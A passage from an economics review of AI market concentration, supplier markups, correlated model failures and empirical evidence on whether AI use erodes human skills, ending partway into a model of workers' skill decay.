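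A slow loss of skill is harder for competition to prevent, even though users bear the loss themselves. Suppose relying on an AI assistant will cost each user $100 in lost ability ten years from now. Buyers who discount at 10 percent a year count this as $39 today. If only one in five expects the loss, it lowers the assistant's value to buyers by only about $8 on average. The buyer may also be an employer who doesn't expect to employ the same people in ten years, and so has less reason to count the loss.

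An assistant that made users practise would probably be slower, so a rival could attract customers by doing all the work for them. Competition would then speed up the loss of skill. Regular tests of what people can do without AI could change this by letting buyers compare assistants before users lost their skills.

A catastrophe mostly harms people outside the company, and the company can pay no more in damages than it owns. There may be no smaller failures to warn buyers. Developers also can't learn from a rival's mistake, as Choi and colleagues assume they can, if nobody survives it or if nobody can withdraw the system afterwards. The race models therefore describe this case better than Tsoy's does.

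Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for part of this risk in advance. If a developer's system had a 1 percent chance each year of doing $5 billion of damage, the premium would have to be at least $50 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk could save the developer $25 million a year, if the insurer could verify that it worked. But insurers that compete for customers may charge too little for rare disasters. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the major developers, preferably one they own jointly.

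## Market concentration in AI and how models represent it

The models of adoption, racing and safety mostly take the number of competing firms as given. To use such a number in a projection, a modeller must first decide which firms to count, and that depends on what "concentration" means. In AI markets, it can mean that a few companies supply AI, that a few companies dominate the industries that use it, or that many companies rely on the same few AI models.

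### Three meanings and three parameters

Projections represent concentration among suppliers as the supplier's markup, because it affects what customers pay. For concentration among users, they use the HHI of each industry that adopts AI, such as banking or retail. Shared reliance on the same models affects how many users have failures at the same time, so projections represent it as the correlation of failures, which is 0 if failures at different firms are unrelated and 1 if all firms fail together.

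These parameters can move in opposite directions. Suppose a developer releases a good open-weight model, and twenty cloud companies compete to run it until its price falls to cost, which brings the markup down to 1. Thousands of small accounting firms can now afford AI and win clients from the largest firms, so the industry's HHI falls. But the correlation of failures rises, because if the model misreads a tax rule, all of these firms make the same mistake in the same week.

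Relying on the same AI model can do harm even if it doesn't raise the average number of failures. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check prescriptions, and each model has a 1 percent chance per year of a faulty update that disables it for a day. On average, one hospital a year loses its system, whether the hospitals use 100 unrelated models or a single one. But with 100 models, the failures come one at a time and neighbouring hospitals can help, while with a single model, all 100 hospitals fail on the same day about once a century. A projection that multiplies the chance of a failure by its usual cost would give the same figure for both cases.

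The average correlation between two users can be written as

H × (correlation on the same model) + (1 − H) × (correlation on different models)

where H is the HHI of the models' shares of users, which equals the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same model. With five equally popular models, H is 0.2. If the correlation is 0.8 for users of the same model and 0.3 for users of different ones, the average is 0.40. More than half of this comes from similarities between the models, which market shares don't show. Developers train on much of the same text, adapt the same open-weight models and rent the same data centres.

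### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Concentration among suppliers varies greatly between layers of the industry. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a 90 percent share for Nvidia in the 2023 market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip. That share implies an HHI of at least 0.81. Google's own AI chips have since become a more serious alternative. Further up the supply chain, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips.

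The cloud market is less concentrated. According to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026), Amazon had 28 percent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 15 percent. If no other company had more than 5 percent, the HHI was between 0.14 and 0.16. The three companies' combined share of 63 percent has hardly changed since 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 percent in the third quarter of that year and 63 percent two years later.

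*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Amazon lost three. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Measured shares also depend on how the market is defined. The OECD cites a combined share of 74 percent for the three largest providers in 2023, well above Synergy's figure for that year.

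Competition is most visible among AI models. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from 2 to 8, and few stayed in that group for more than a few months. These counts don't measure sales, and the OECD says sales data are hard to obtain. They also include cheap models that are far less capable than the best ones. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count only three developers at the frontier, "maybe three and a half".

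The OECD describes the risks of concentration in AI applications but gives no market shares. A company that sells office software or a phone operating system can bundle its own AI assistant or make it the default. One assistant could therefore dominate a market even if dozens of developers offer good models.

### Open-weight models and fast followers

Some economists fear that AI is a natural monopoly, an industry that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model costs a great deal but answering another question costs little, so the largest supplier can spread the training cost over the most customers. Its users may also provide data that improve its next model, which would then attract more users.

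Goldstein and Salib reply that a developer can match the best model six months later for a small fraction of what it cost to build. Each further improvement multiplies the computing power needed, so a developer that stops slightly short of the frontier avoids most of the expense. Better algorithms reduce the cost further. Goldstein and Salib also argue that user data matter less now that models learn largely by practising on problems with checkable answers.

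In that case, followers limit what the leaders can charge. In their May 2026 essay *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), with Claude Opus 4.6, priced at $25. Switching between them requires little more than changing a setting. If the better model saves a customer $10 more on a job than the cheaper one does, its developer can charge at most $10 more for that job.

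Falling prices fit this account. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. But AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots. If an agent needs ten times as many tokens for a job, the job costs twice as much even after an 80 percent fall in the price per token.

The ceiling also depends on how close the followers remain. A commenter on the essay, who had helped write an earlier proposal for a European public AI laboratory, cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Even if the lag stays at six months, the gap in ability grows when progress speeds up.

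Prices and profits don't directly measure the markup. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a margin of about 5 percent. A developer can have a margin this low and still have a high markup, because training costs reduce its profit but don't enter the markup.

Competition between developers does not lower their suppliers' markups. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that much of the profit will go to Nvidia, TSMC and the three main makers of memory chips. They cite a projection that AI chips would rise from 9 percent of production on TSMC's N3 process in 2025 to 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Markups along a supply chain multiply. If computing is a developer's only running cost, a chip markup of 2 and a developer markup of 1.2 make the final price 2.4 times the underlying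 cost.

### When the profits go abroad

A high markup matters more to a country that imports its AI. Suppose firms pay call-centre workers $100 million a year, and a foreign supplier can provide AI that does the same work at a cost of $30 million. The displaced workers find less productive jobs and earn $50 million. If the supplier sells at cost, firms and their customers save $70 million, workers lose $50 million and the country gains $20 million.

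If the supplier charges $90 million instead, firms still adopt AI because they save $10 million, but the country loses $40 million. The country breaks even at a price of $50 million, which is a markup of 1.67. With a domestic supplier, the country would gain $20 million at either price, but at $90 million the supplier's owners would receive $60 million while workers lost $50 million.

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study this problem in a model of a whole economy. Firms in one sector can replace all their unskilled workers with imported AI. The displaced workers move to the other sector, where crowding lowers their wages. The AI supplier charges each firm a usage fee for every unit the firm produces and may add a fixed access fee.

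Firms adopt only if AI is cheaper than going back to the old method, which limits the fees:

highest usage fee = C × (F ÷ (F + a))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1)) − L

C is the cost of making a unit the old way, L is the cost of the labour still needed with AI, F is a firm's other fixed cost, and a is the access fee. The parameter σ measures how strongly customers react to price differences between firms. When rivals adopt AI, wages fall and the old method becomes cheaper, so widespread adoption limits what the supplier can charge.

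Suppose C is $9, L is $3 and σ is 3. Without an access fee, the supplier can charge up to $6 per unit. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $4, the supplier can add an access fee worth 65 percent of F before firms give up AI, assuming wages stay the same. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees.

The access fee also increases concentration among users. In the model, the number of firms is proportional to total spending divided by F + a. If spending stays the same, an access fee of 65 percent of F reduces the number of firms from 100 to about 60 and raises the HHI from 0.010 to 0.017. Customers then have fewer products to choose from.

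Displaced workers may suffer what Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". Suppose their pay falls by 10 percent and they spend half of their income on goods made with AI. If cheap AI lowers the price of those goods by 15 percent, the workers' real pay falls by about 3 percent. If the AI supplier raises its fees so that the goods are only 5 percent cheaper than before AI, real pay falls by about 8 percent. In many older models of automation, firms rehire some workers when machines become more expensive. In their model, a firm either adopts AI fully or not at all, so a small increase in fees raises prices without restoring any jobs.

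The second harm may not occur, because higher fees shrink the sector that uses AI, and the skilled workers who leave it may make displaced workers more productive in their new jobs.

Athey and Scott Morton don't fit the model to data, so it shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Its accounts also don't balance. The country exports nothing and households spend all their income on domestic goods, so firms' revenue equals domestic income. Yet firms must pay out all of that income plus the fees for imported AI. A projection would need to add exports or foreign borrowing to cover those fees.

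### Why concentration among users may rise and then fall

Large firms usually adopt AI first because they can spread the cost of reorganising over more sales. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, argues that AI makes industries more concentrated at first but less concentrated as adoption spreads.

In one model, firms differ in productivity and must pay a fixed cost to use AI, so only the more productive ones adopt it. When AI becomes cheaper, firms that already use it lower their costs and gain customers, which raises concentration. Some smaller firms also start using it and win customers back, which lowers concentration. The net effect is to raise concentration when few firms use AI and to lower it once more than about 15 percent of firms do.

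For example, suppose one firm has 40 percent of an industry's sales and six others have 10 percent each, for an HHI of 0.22. The large firm adopts AI and grows to 55 percent, leaving the others with 7.5 percent each, and the HHI rises to 0.34. Three of the small firms then adopt AI and grow to 12 percent each, while the large firm falls to 46 percent and the other three small firms fall to 6 percent each. The HHI falls to 0.27.

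Firooz and colleagues calibrated the model by taking some inputs from earlier research, assuming others, and choosing the last five so that the model would come close to matching five facts about the United States.

| | United States | Model |
|---|---|---|
| AI jobs as a share of all jobs | 2.56% | 2.56% |
| Growth in AI jobs relative to the fall in AI's price | 0.125 | 0.128 |
| Share of firms that use AI | 18% | 15.2% |
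| Share of employment at those firms | 32% | 33.8% |
| Pay of skilled relative to unskilled workers | 1.65 | 1.61 |

The first row uses job postings that require AI skills. For the second row, Firooz and colleagues divided a 5.3-fold rise in the share of such postings since 2010 by a 43-fold fall in the relative price of GPUs. They extrapolated part of that price fall. The last row compares university graduates with people who finished only high school.

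Firooz and colleagues expect further adoption to reduce concentration now that 18 percent of American firms use AI. The forecast is right only if they have accurately located the turning point, where concentration stops rising with adoption and starts to fall, and their calibrated model is almost exactly at that point. The turning point probably also depends on how concentration is measured. They use the sales share of the largest tenth of firms, which new adopters start to reduce only when they come from outside that tenth. Firooz and colleagues find the same rise and fall in the share of the top 1 percent.

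Their evidence from American industries supports the predicted rise in concentration better than the predicted decline. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's growth in AI job postings was associated with a rise of about 30 percent in its HHI. Between 2019 and 2025, the relationship was close to zero. This is consistent with an economy near the turning point, but no decline has appeared yet. The sales data also cover only publicly listed companies, so they leave out most of the small firms that should cause the decline.

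Concentration and markups among firms that use AI need not move together. If adoption spreads because AI gets cheaper, the average markup in the model keeps rising even after concentration starts to fall, because existing users keep part of their savings as profit. If adoption spreads because AI becomes easier to install, the average markup rises and then falls, as concentration does. In the data, markups rose with AI use in both periods. A modeller therefore can't calculate users' markups from their HHI alone.

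The model is of little use for studying concentration among AI suppliers. New suppliers can enter freely, but each charges a markup of 1.5 however many there are.

### How a socially minded monopolist would price AI

Several AI companies say they aim to benefit society as well as their shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculate how this aim would affect prices. They assume that one company controls an AI that can do a particular job as well as a person, and that the AI's only competitors are the people who already do that job. Restrepo serves on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

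A monopolist that cares only about profit follows Lerner's rule:

(price − cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ ε

Here ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 in the formula with a number M that reflects the company's aims. If the company also values the gains to customers, M falls towards zero and the price towards cost. Concern for displaced workers raises M, because a higher price slows their replacement. This concern fades as workers move to other occupations, at an assumed rate of 4 percent a year.

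Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI does each job at half the cost of a worker. In the table, a company that values welfare will give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy. The planner is a hypothetical government that controls the supply of AI and weighs welfare and job stability but has no profit motive.

| Aim | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
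|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Profit and total welfare | about 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Profit and stable jobs | above 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Profit, welfare, equality and stable jobs | 1.33 for low-paid jobs, 1.15 for high-paid jobs | 1.20 |
| Planner | 1.07 for low-paid jobs, under 1.01 for high-paid jobs | 1.00 |

The profit-maximising markup rises over time because fewer people remain to compete with the AI. Concern about inequality makes little difference to prices, partly because low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. The average cashier's household, for example, is at the 42nd percentile of the income distribution.

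Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a company with great market power helps society most by using less of it, except perhaps just after launch. But this lowers workers' wages further, because AI and people do identical work in the model, so wages in the occupation fall to the price of AI. Under the paper's formulas, wages fall at launch by 34 percent if the company maximises profit, 42 percent if it also values total welfare, and 50 percent if it sells at cost.

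A supplier's markup already discourages automation, which also complicates the case for taxing it. In the layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the tax that corrected ten firms' over-automation added 0.27 to AI's cost of 0.6. A supplier charging 1.45 times that cost would also raise the price to 0.87 and have the same effect on adoption, but the supplier would receive the money instead of the government. If the supplier already charged that much, adding the full tax would stop adoption.

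Lehr and Restrepo leave out existential risk and, in the main model, competition between AI suppliers. In an extension, several equal suppliers each decide how much to sell. Once AI has replaced all the workers in an occupation, profit-maximising suppliers follow the rule

(price − cost) ÷ price = HHI ÷ ε

With ε at 3, the markup is 1.50 for a monopolist, 1.20 for two suppliers, 1.13 for three and 1.09 for four. Good open-weight alternatives would make customers more sensitive to price, and if this raised ε to 6, the markup with three suppliers would fall to 1.06.

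A projection can use this formula to estimate a price from supplier concentration, but the result depends on how suppliers compete. Two suppliers that sold identical services and competed directly on price could be enough to bring the price down to cost, while four that avoided undercutting one another might charge as much as a single supplier would.

### When adoption changes the number of competitors

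More spending on AI attracts new suppliers, while higher training costs drive some out. A modeller should therefore calculate concentration along with adoption rather than set its value for each year in advance.

One simple way is to let suppliers enter until their profits just cover their fixed costs. With N equal suppliers and total sales R, each sells R ÷ N and keeps a fraction 1 ÷ (Nε) of it after running costs. If each also has a fixed cost K per year, the market has room for

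N = √(R ÷ (εK))

suppliers, rounded down. With sales of $270 billion, fixed costs of $10 billion and ε at 3, there is room for three. If wider adoption quadruples sales and fixed costs stay the same, there is room for six, and the markup falls from 1.13 to 1.06.

But fixed costs are also rising. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If K grows at that rate while sales double each year, after two years sales reach $1,080 billion and fixed costs reach $58 billion. The market then has room for only two suppliers, and the markup rises to 1.20 even though adoption has grown. Fast followers would weaken this effect, because they pay much less for training.

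In a projection, the number of suppliers each year sets the markup, which affects how many firms adopt AI. Adoption then determines the HHI of the industries that use AI, which changes the share of harm that each firm takes into account. Adoption also determines the suppliers' sales, and so how many suppliers remain the next year. If the suppliers are the AI developers, any race model used with the projection must have the same number of developers, because that number affects how fast they move.

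If having more users helps a supplier improve faster, a small early lead may decide whether the market ends up with one supplier or several. The modeller should then run the projection from several starting points and look for a tipping point between these outcomes.

To test a competition policy, the modeller should change something the policy can affect, such as the cost of entry or access to chips, and let concentration adjust. Changing the HHI alone would leave out the policy's other effects. Cheaper access to chips, for example, would lower existing suppliers' costs as well as bring in new suppliers.

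Estimates from past data also require caution. Industries with more AI may be more concentrated because AI helped large firms grow, because large firms adopted AI sooner, or because something else caused both. To separate these explanations, researchers need a change that directly affected only AI adoption or only concentration, such as a court decision that blocked a merger between two AI suppliers.

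Measuring how correlated firms' AI failures are requires data on which model each firm uses and how often different models make the same mistakes. The number of suppliers isn't a substitute for this data, because ten new cloud companies that all run the same open-weight model would lower the price of AI without making users' failures any more independent.

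## Evidence on whether AI use erodes human skill

When an AI model that many firms share fails, the damage depends on how well people can still do the work without it. Researchers have begun to measure this by testing people without AI after they have used it. Some doctors and pupils did worse than before, or worse than people who had never used AI, while some lawyers and call-centre workers did better.

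### What counts as losing a skill

Deskilling is a fall in the skill stock, the ability to do the work without AI, among people who once had the skill. Drivers who could once cross a city from memory but now need satellite navigation have lost a skill, whereas drivers who have used it since their first lesson never acquired one. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats the second case as the more awkward problem for employers. People usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it, so the first group would probably need less time to learn to manage without the device.

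Dependence is how much performance would fall if the AI were removed. A translator who scores 70 out of 100 alone and 90 with AI has a dependence of 20 points. If a better AI raises the assisted score to 95, dependence rises to 25 points, even though the translator's unaided skill hasn't changed. If the unaided score then drops to 60 while the assisted score stays at 95, dependence rises to 35 points, and deskilling accounts for 10 of them.

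Losing some skills does no harm. Many adults who learned long division at school can no longer do it on paper, but they rarely suffer for it because calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace. They still need a rough sense of numbers, so that if they multiply 48 by 52 and get 24,960, they notice that the answer is ten times too large. A child who never learns arithmetic may not notice such an error, and may also struggle with algebra later.

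The autopilot does most of the flying on an airliner, but it can disconnect when instruments fail, which is when flying by hand is hardest. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The crew lost control of the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The expected harm from losing a skill is the chance that someone will need it multiplied by the harm if they don't have it. Both are small for long division, but the harm from being unable to fly by hand is enormous, so regulators make pilots practise in simulators even though the chance of needing the skill is small.

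Many jobs that use AI are more like the pilot's than the calculator user's. A doctor or programmer who has to check the AI's output needs the skill every day, even if the AI never breaks down.

### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The most widely cited evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark likely adenomas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. Doctors had the AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations before and after it arrived.

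*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all the doctors had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for 19 of them. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations, a fall of about a fifth. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from 6 to 37 percent.

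The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between the examinations. But they didn't assign patients at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patient examined without AI could explain part of the fall. Doctors may also have done worse without losing ability, because Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular AI use makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without AI. Doctors could regain their focus much faster than a forgotten skill.

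Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

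| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because a fall of 11 to 24 percent in the odds of detection would be consistent with both. In the Polish study, AI exposure lowered the odds of finding an adenoma by between 11 and 47 percent. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the range is from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a polyp.

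Experienced doctors in Norway also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to the AI, and people who don't rely on a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it.

The studies also differ in when they measured unaided work. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while still using AI on others. The Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped using AI, and for the experienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase came about four months after the average examination with AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, but their trial can't confirm this because nobody tested the doctors without AI during the months when they were using it.

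Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. Three of them performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues make the same objection about learning to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

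Evidence over longer periods is less exact. Ehsan and colleagues spent a year studying cancer specialists who used AI and described a gradual dulling of judgment, which they called "intuition rust". Their account suggests what to look for but doesn't give a rate of skill loss. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the accountants lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is better evidence of forgetting than the Polish study, but it doesn't show how quickly the accountants forgot.

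### Pupils and programmers who learned less

Beginners have little skill to lose, so studies of them test whether AI stops them from learning. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in mathematics. One group practised with a chatbot that would give them answers, another used an AI tutor that pushed them to work through the problem, and a third had ordinary lessons without AI.

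During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. Then all of them took an exam without AI. The chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the pupils who had no AI during practice, while the tutor group scored about the same as those pupils.

The researchers assigned the tools at random, so the difference between the two AI groups is good evidence that a tool's design affects how much pupils learn. Scores achieved with AI help can also greatly overstate learning. The tutor group's practice results more than doubled, but these pupils had learned no more than pupils in ordinary lessons. The trial covered particular topics in mathematics and didn't follow pupils for years, so it can't show whether the chatbot group caught up.

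Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar gap among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, but all its members completed both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

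Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then let AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
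| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Let AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who used AI to understand the library did about as well as those without AI. But the groups were very small, participants chose their own way of working, and the more curious ones might have scored higher with any tool.

The session lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people had just learned, not what they would remember later. Anthropic described the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, and the AI users scored lower on average at every level of experience. Even experienced workers can fail to learn something new if AI does it for them. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, which need fewer instructions and so give users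 less reason to think about the task.

In their early trials on one recruitment platform, between a quarter and a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The main study used screen recordings to prevent this. As more people use AI by habit, measuring what they can do without it will become harder.

### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) tested working professionals over a longer period. The study recruited 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms and randomly gave 90 of them an AI drafting tool that they could use in their everyday work for three months. The other 43 worked without it. Lawyers from a separate firm graded the test tasks without knowing who had used AI.

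Lawyers' patent drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better with the tool after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 days. A gain of 0.34 moves a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100. Less experienced lawyers improved most.

After the second draft, both groups corrected a patent application full of deliberate errors, this time without AI. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that lawyers who had used AI for three months scored on average 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, the gain was 0.45. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that they had both more strong scores and more weak ones.

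Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understand the work can learn from it. His claim is plausible, but the evidence about juniors is thin. Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the trial, notes that only 24 junior lawyers took the unaided test, 7 of them from the group without AI. In a simple comparison of groups that small, the standard error is about 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the gain among senior lawyers, so juniors might have gained or lost as much as seniors gained.

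Taken at face value, the result means that junior lawyers who used AI were on average as good at the unaided task as those who had practised without it, so it doesn't show that they lost skill.

The gain among senior lawyers is also uncertain. AI generated the flawed application they corrected, so lawyers who had spent three months reading AI drafts may have had practice spotting that kind of mistake. About a third of each group didn't take the final test. Google paid for the study and made the tool, six of the seven researchers worked there, and the firms regularly draft patents for the company.

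### Workers who kept what they had learned

Evidence from call centres is more encouraging about beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. With the assistant, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled workers improved most.

The researchers used outages of the AI assistant to see how workers performed without it. Tsipursky reports that people who had used the AI kept some of their gains. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best performers. Workers may have learned because they saw at once how customers reacted to the replies they edited, whereas a pupil who copies an answer learns nothing from it. No trial has tested this explanation directly. The outages also weren't a planned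 experiment, and they were too short to show how much skill workers would keep over months without AI.

In other studies, the gains disappeared when people no longer had AI. Shen and Tamkin cite Wu and colleagues, who found that people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants without technical training and compared it to an exoskeleton, because the consultants could do data science only while they had it. The people in these studies depended on AI for part of their performance, but there is no sign that they had lost any skill.

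*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which cut off many people at once. The study covered 36,000 users of the programming site GitHub. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. Programmers therefore depended little on ChatGPT. But it had been available for only four months, too short a time for much skill to fade, and the AI systems of 2026 are far more capable.

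Errors caused by bad AI advice can be mistaken for deskilling. In a study of 758 consultants, those with AI were 19 percent less likely to solve a problem that the researchers had chosen because AI would get it wrong. The consultants had not necessarily lost any knowledge and might have solved the problem without AI. Projections that count such errors as lost skill would overstate the lasting damage, because people could correct them by ignoring the AI.

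Surveys are weaker evidence. Gerlich found that people who often use AI tend to score lower on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

### What a model can take from these results

A model that treats skill as a stock requires estimates of how fast the stock falls when people stop practising and how fast it recovers. The table lists the closest measurements.

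| What a model needs | Closest measurement | Time with AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss among experts | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in Poland | Up to 3 months | Repeated tests, and a way to separate skill from attention |
| Recovery without AI | No significant change among Norwegian doctors | Several months | Evidence that they had lost skill first |
| Learning that beginners miss | Exam scores 17% lower with a chatbot | Practice sessions | Later tests |
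| Extra learning by experts | 0.45 standard deviations among senior lawyers | 3 months | Tests months after they stop using AI |
| Effect of using AI for more of the work | None | – | A trial that varies the share |

The Polish figure comes closest to a rate of skill loss, but converting it into one requires a further assumption. If the doctors lost a fixed fraction of their detection rate every month from the day the AI arrived, they would have to lose about 15 percent a month to average a 21 percent loss over three months. After a year, they would find adenomas in only 4 percent of patients, which is hard to believe for doctors who still perform colonoscopies every week. Alternatively, their detection rate could have dropped to 22.4 percent at once and stayed there. The published averages fit both patterns equally well, but a second test six months later would distinguish them.

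No study has measured how people recover skills they lost through using AI. Researchers would have to show the loss, take the AI away and test people several times as they practised again. Without this evidence, a modeller can't tell whether a firm that lost its AI would need a week or two years to return to its earlier output.

Experience does not affect the results in a consistent direction. Among experienced workers, doctors in Poland got worse and patent lawyers got better. Among beginners, pupils with the chatbot learned less, while call-centre workers seem to have learned more. A model that assigned losses to novices and gains to experts would contradict half of this evidence.

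How much thinking people still do when they use AI may affect their skills more than their experience does. Two accountants might each use AI for half of their tasks, one checking every calculation and the other filing the results unread. Only the accountant who checks the calculations is practising, even though both have the same adoption rate. A model therefore needs a separate parameter for how much people still practise when they use AI. Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that a tool's design can change what people learn, but it doesn't measure that parameter.

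The studies' measurements are also hard to convert into economic output. A doctor who finds a fifth fewer adenomas still examines just as many patients, and the harm appears years later as cancers, so the decline can't be treated as a fifth less output. To use the patent result, a modeller would have to know what an improvement of 0.45 standard deviations is worth to a client.

Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that current data can't show whether AI erodes skill formation across a whole population. AI companies can see which tasks people bring to their systems, but not whether those people become better at doing them alone. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to regular tests of their unaided ability, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. If such a study ran for several years and included periods without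 AI, it could supply most of the missing data.

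## Skill loss as a choice by workers and managers

Experiments have not yet shown how fast skills decline, but economists can still model the decision to let them decline. A worker may knowingly give up some skill for higher output now, or a manager may make that choice on the worker's behalf. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) compares the two cases in a single model.

### Output now, skill later

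In the model, a worker with skill S gives a share u of the work to AI. Yearly output is

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what the worker does alone. In the second, α is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β is how much more it adds for each unit of the user's skill. γ makes further use less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

α and β depend on both the AI and how people use it. When a language model fills in standard reports, α is high and β is low, because a senior partner gets little more out of it than a new recruit does. For strategic advice to a client, α is low and β is high, because the AI contributes little unless the user knows what to ask.

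Skill changes according to

yearly change in skill = κ(1 − u)(P − S) − κuS

P is the worker's potential, meaning the skill they would reach by always working unaided, and κ is the rate of both learning and forgetting. Practice closes the gap between skill and potential, while reliance on AI wears skill away. The two effects balance at the steady state

S = P(1 − u)

An analyst who gives half the work to AI therefore ends up at half their potential. If κ is 0.3, the analyst's skill moves halfway to that level in 2.3 years.

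### A loss worth accepting

In the simplest case, β is 1, and AI adds the same amount to a novice's output as to an expert's. Suppose P, α and γ are all 1, κ is 0.3 and the worker's discount rate, δ, is 0.1 a year.

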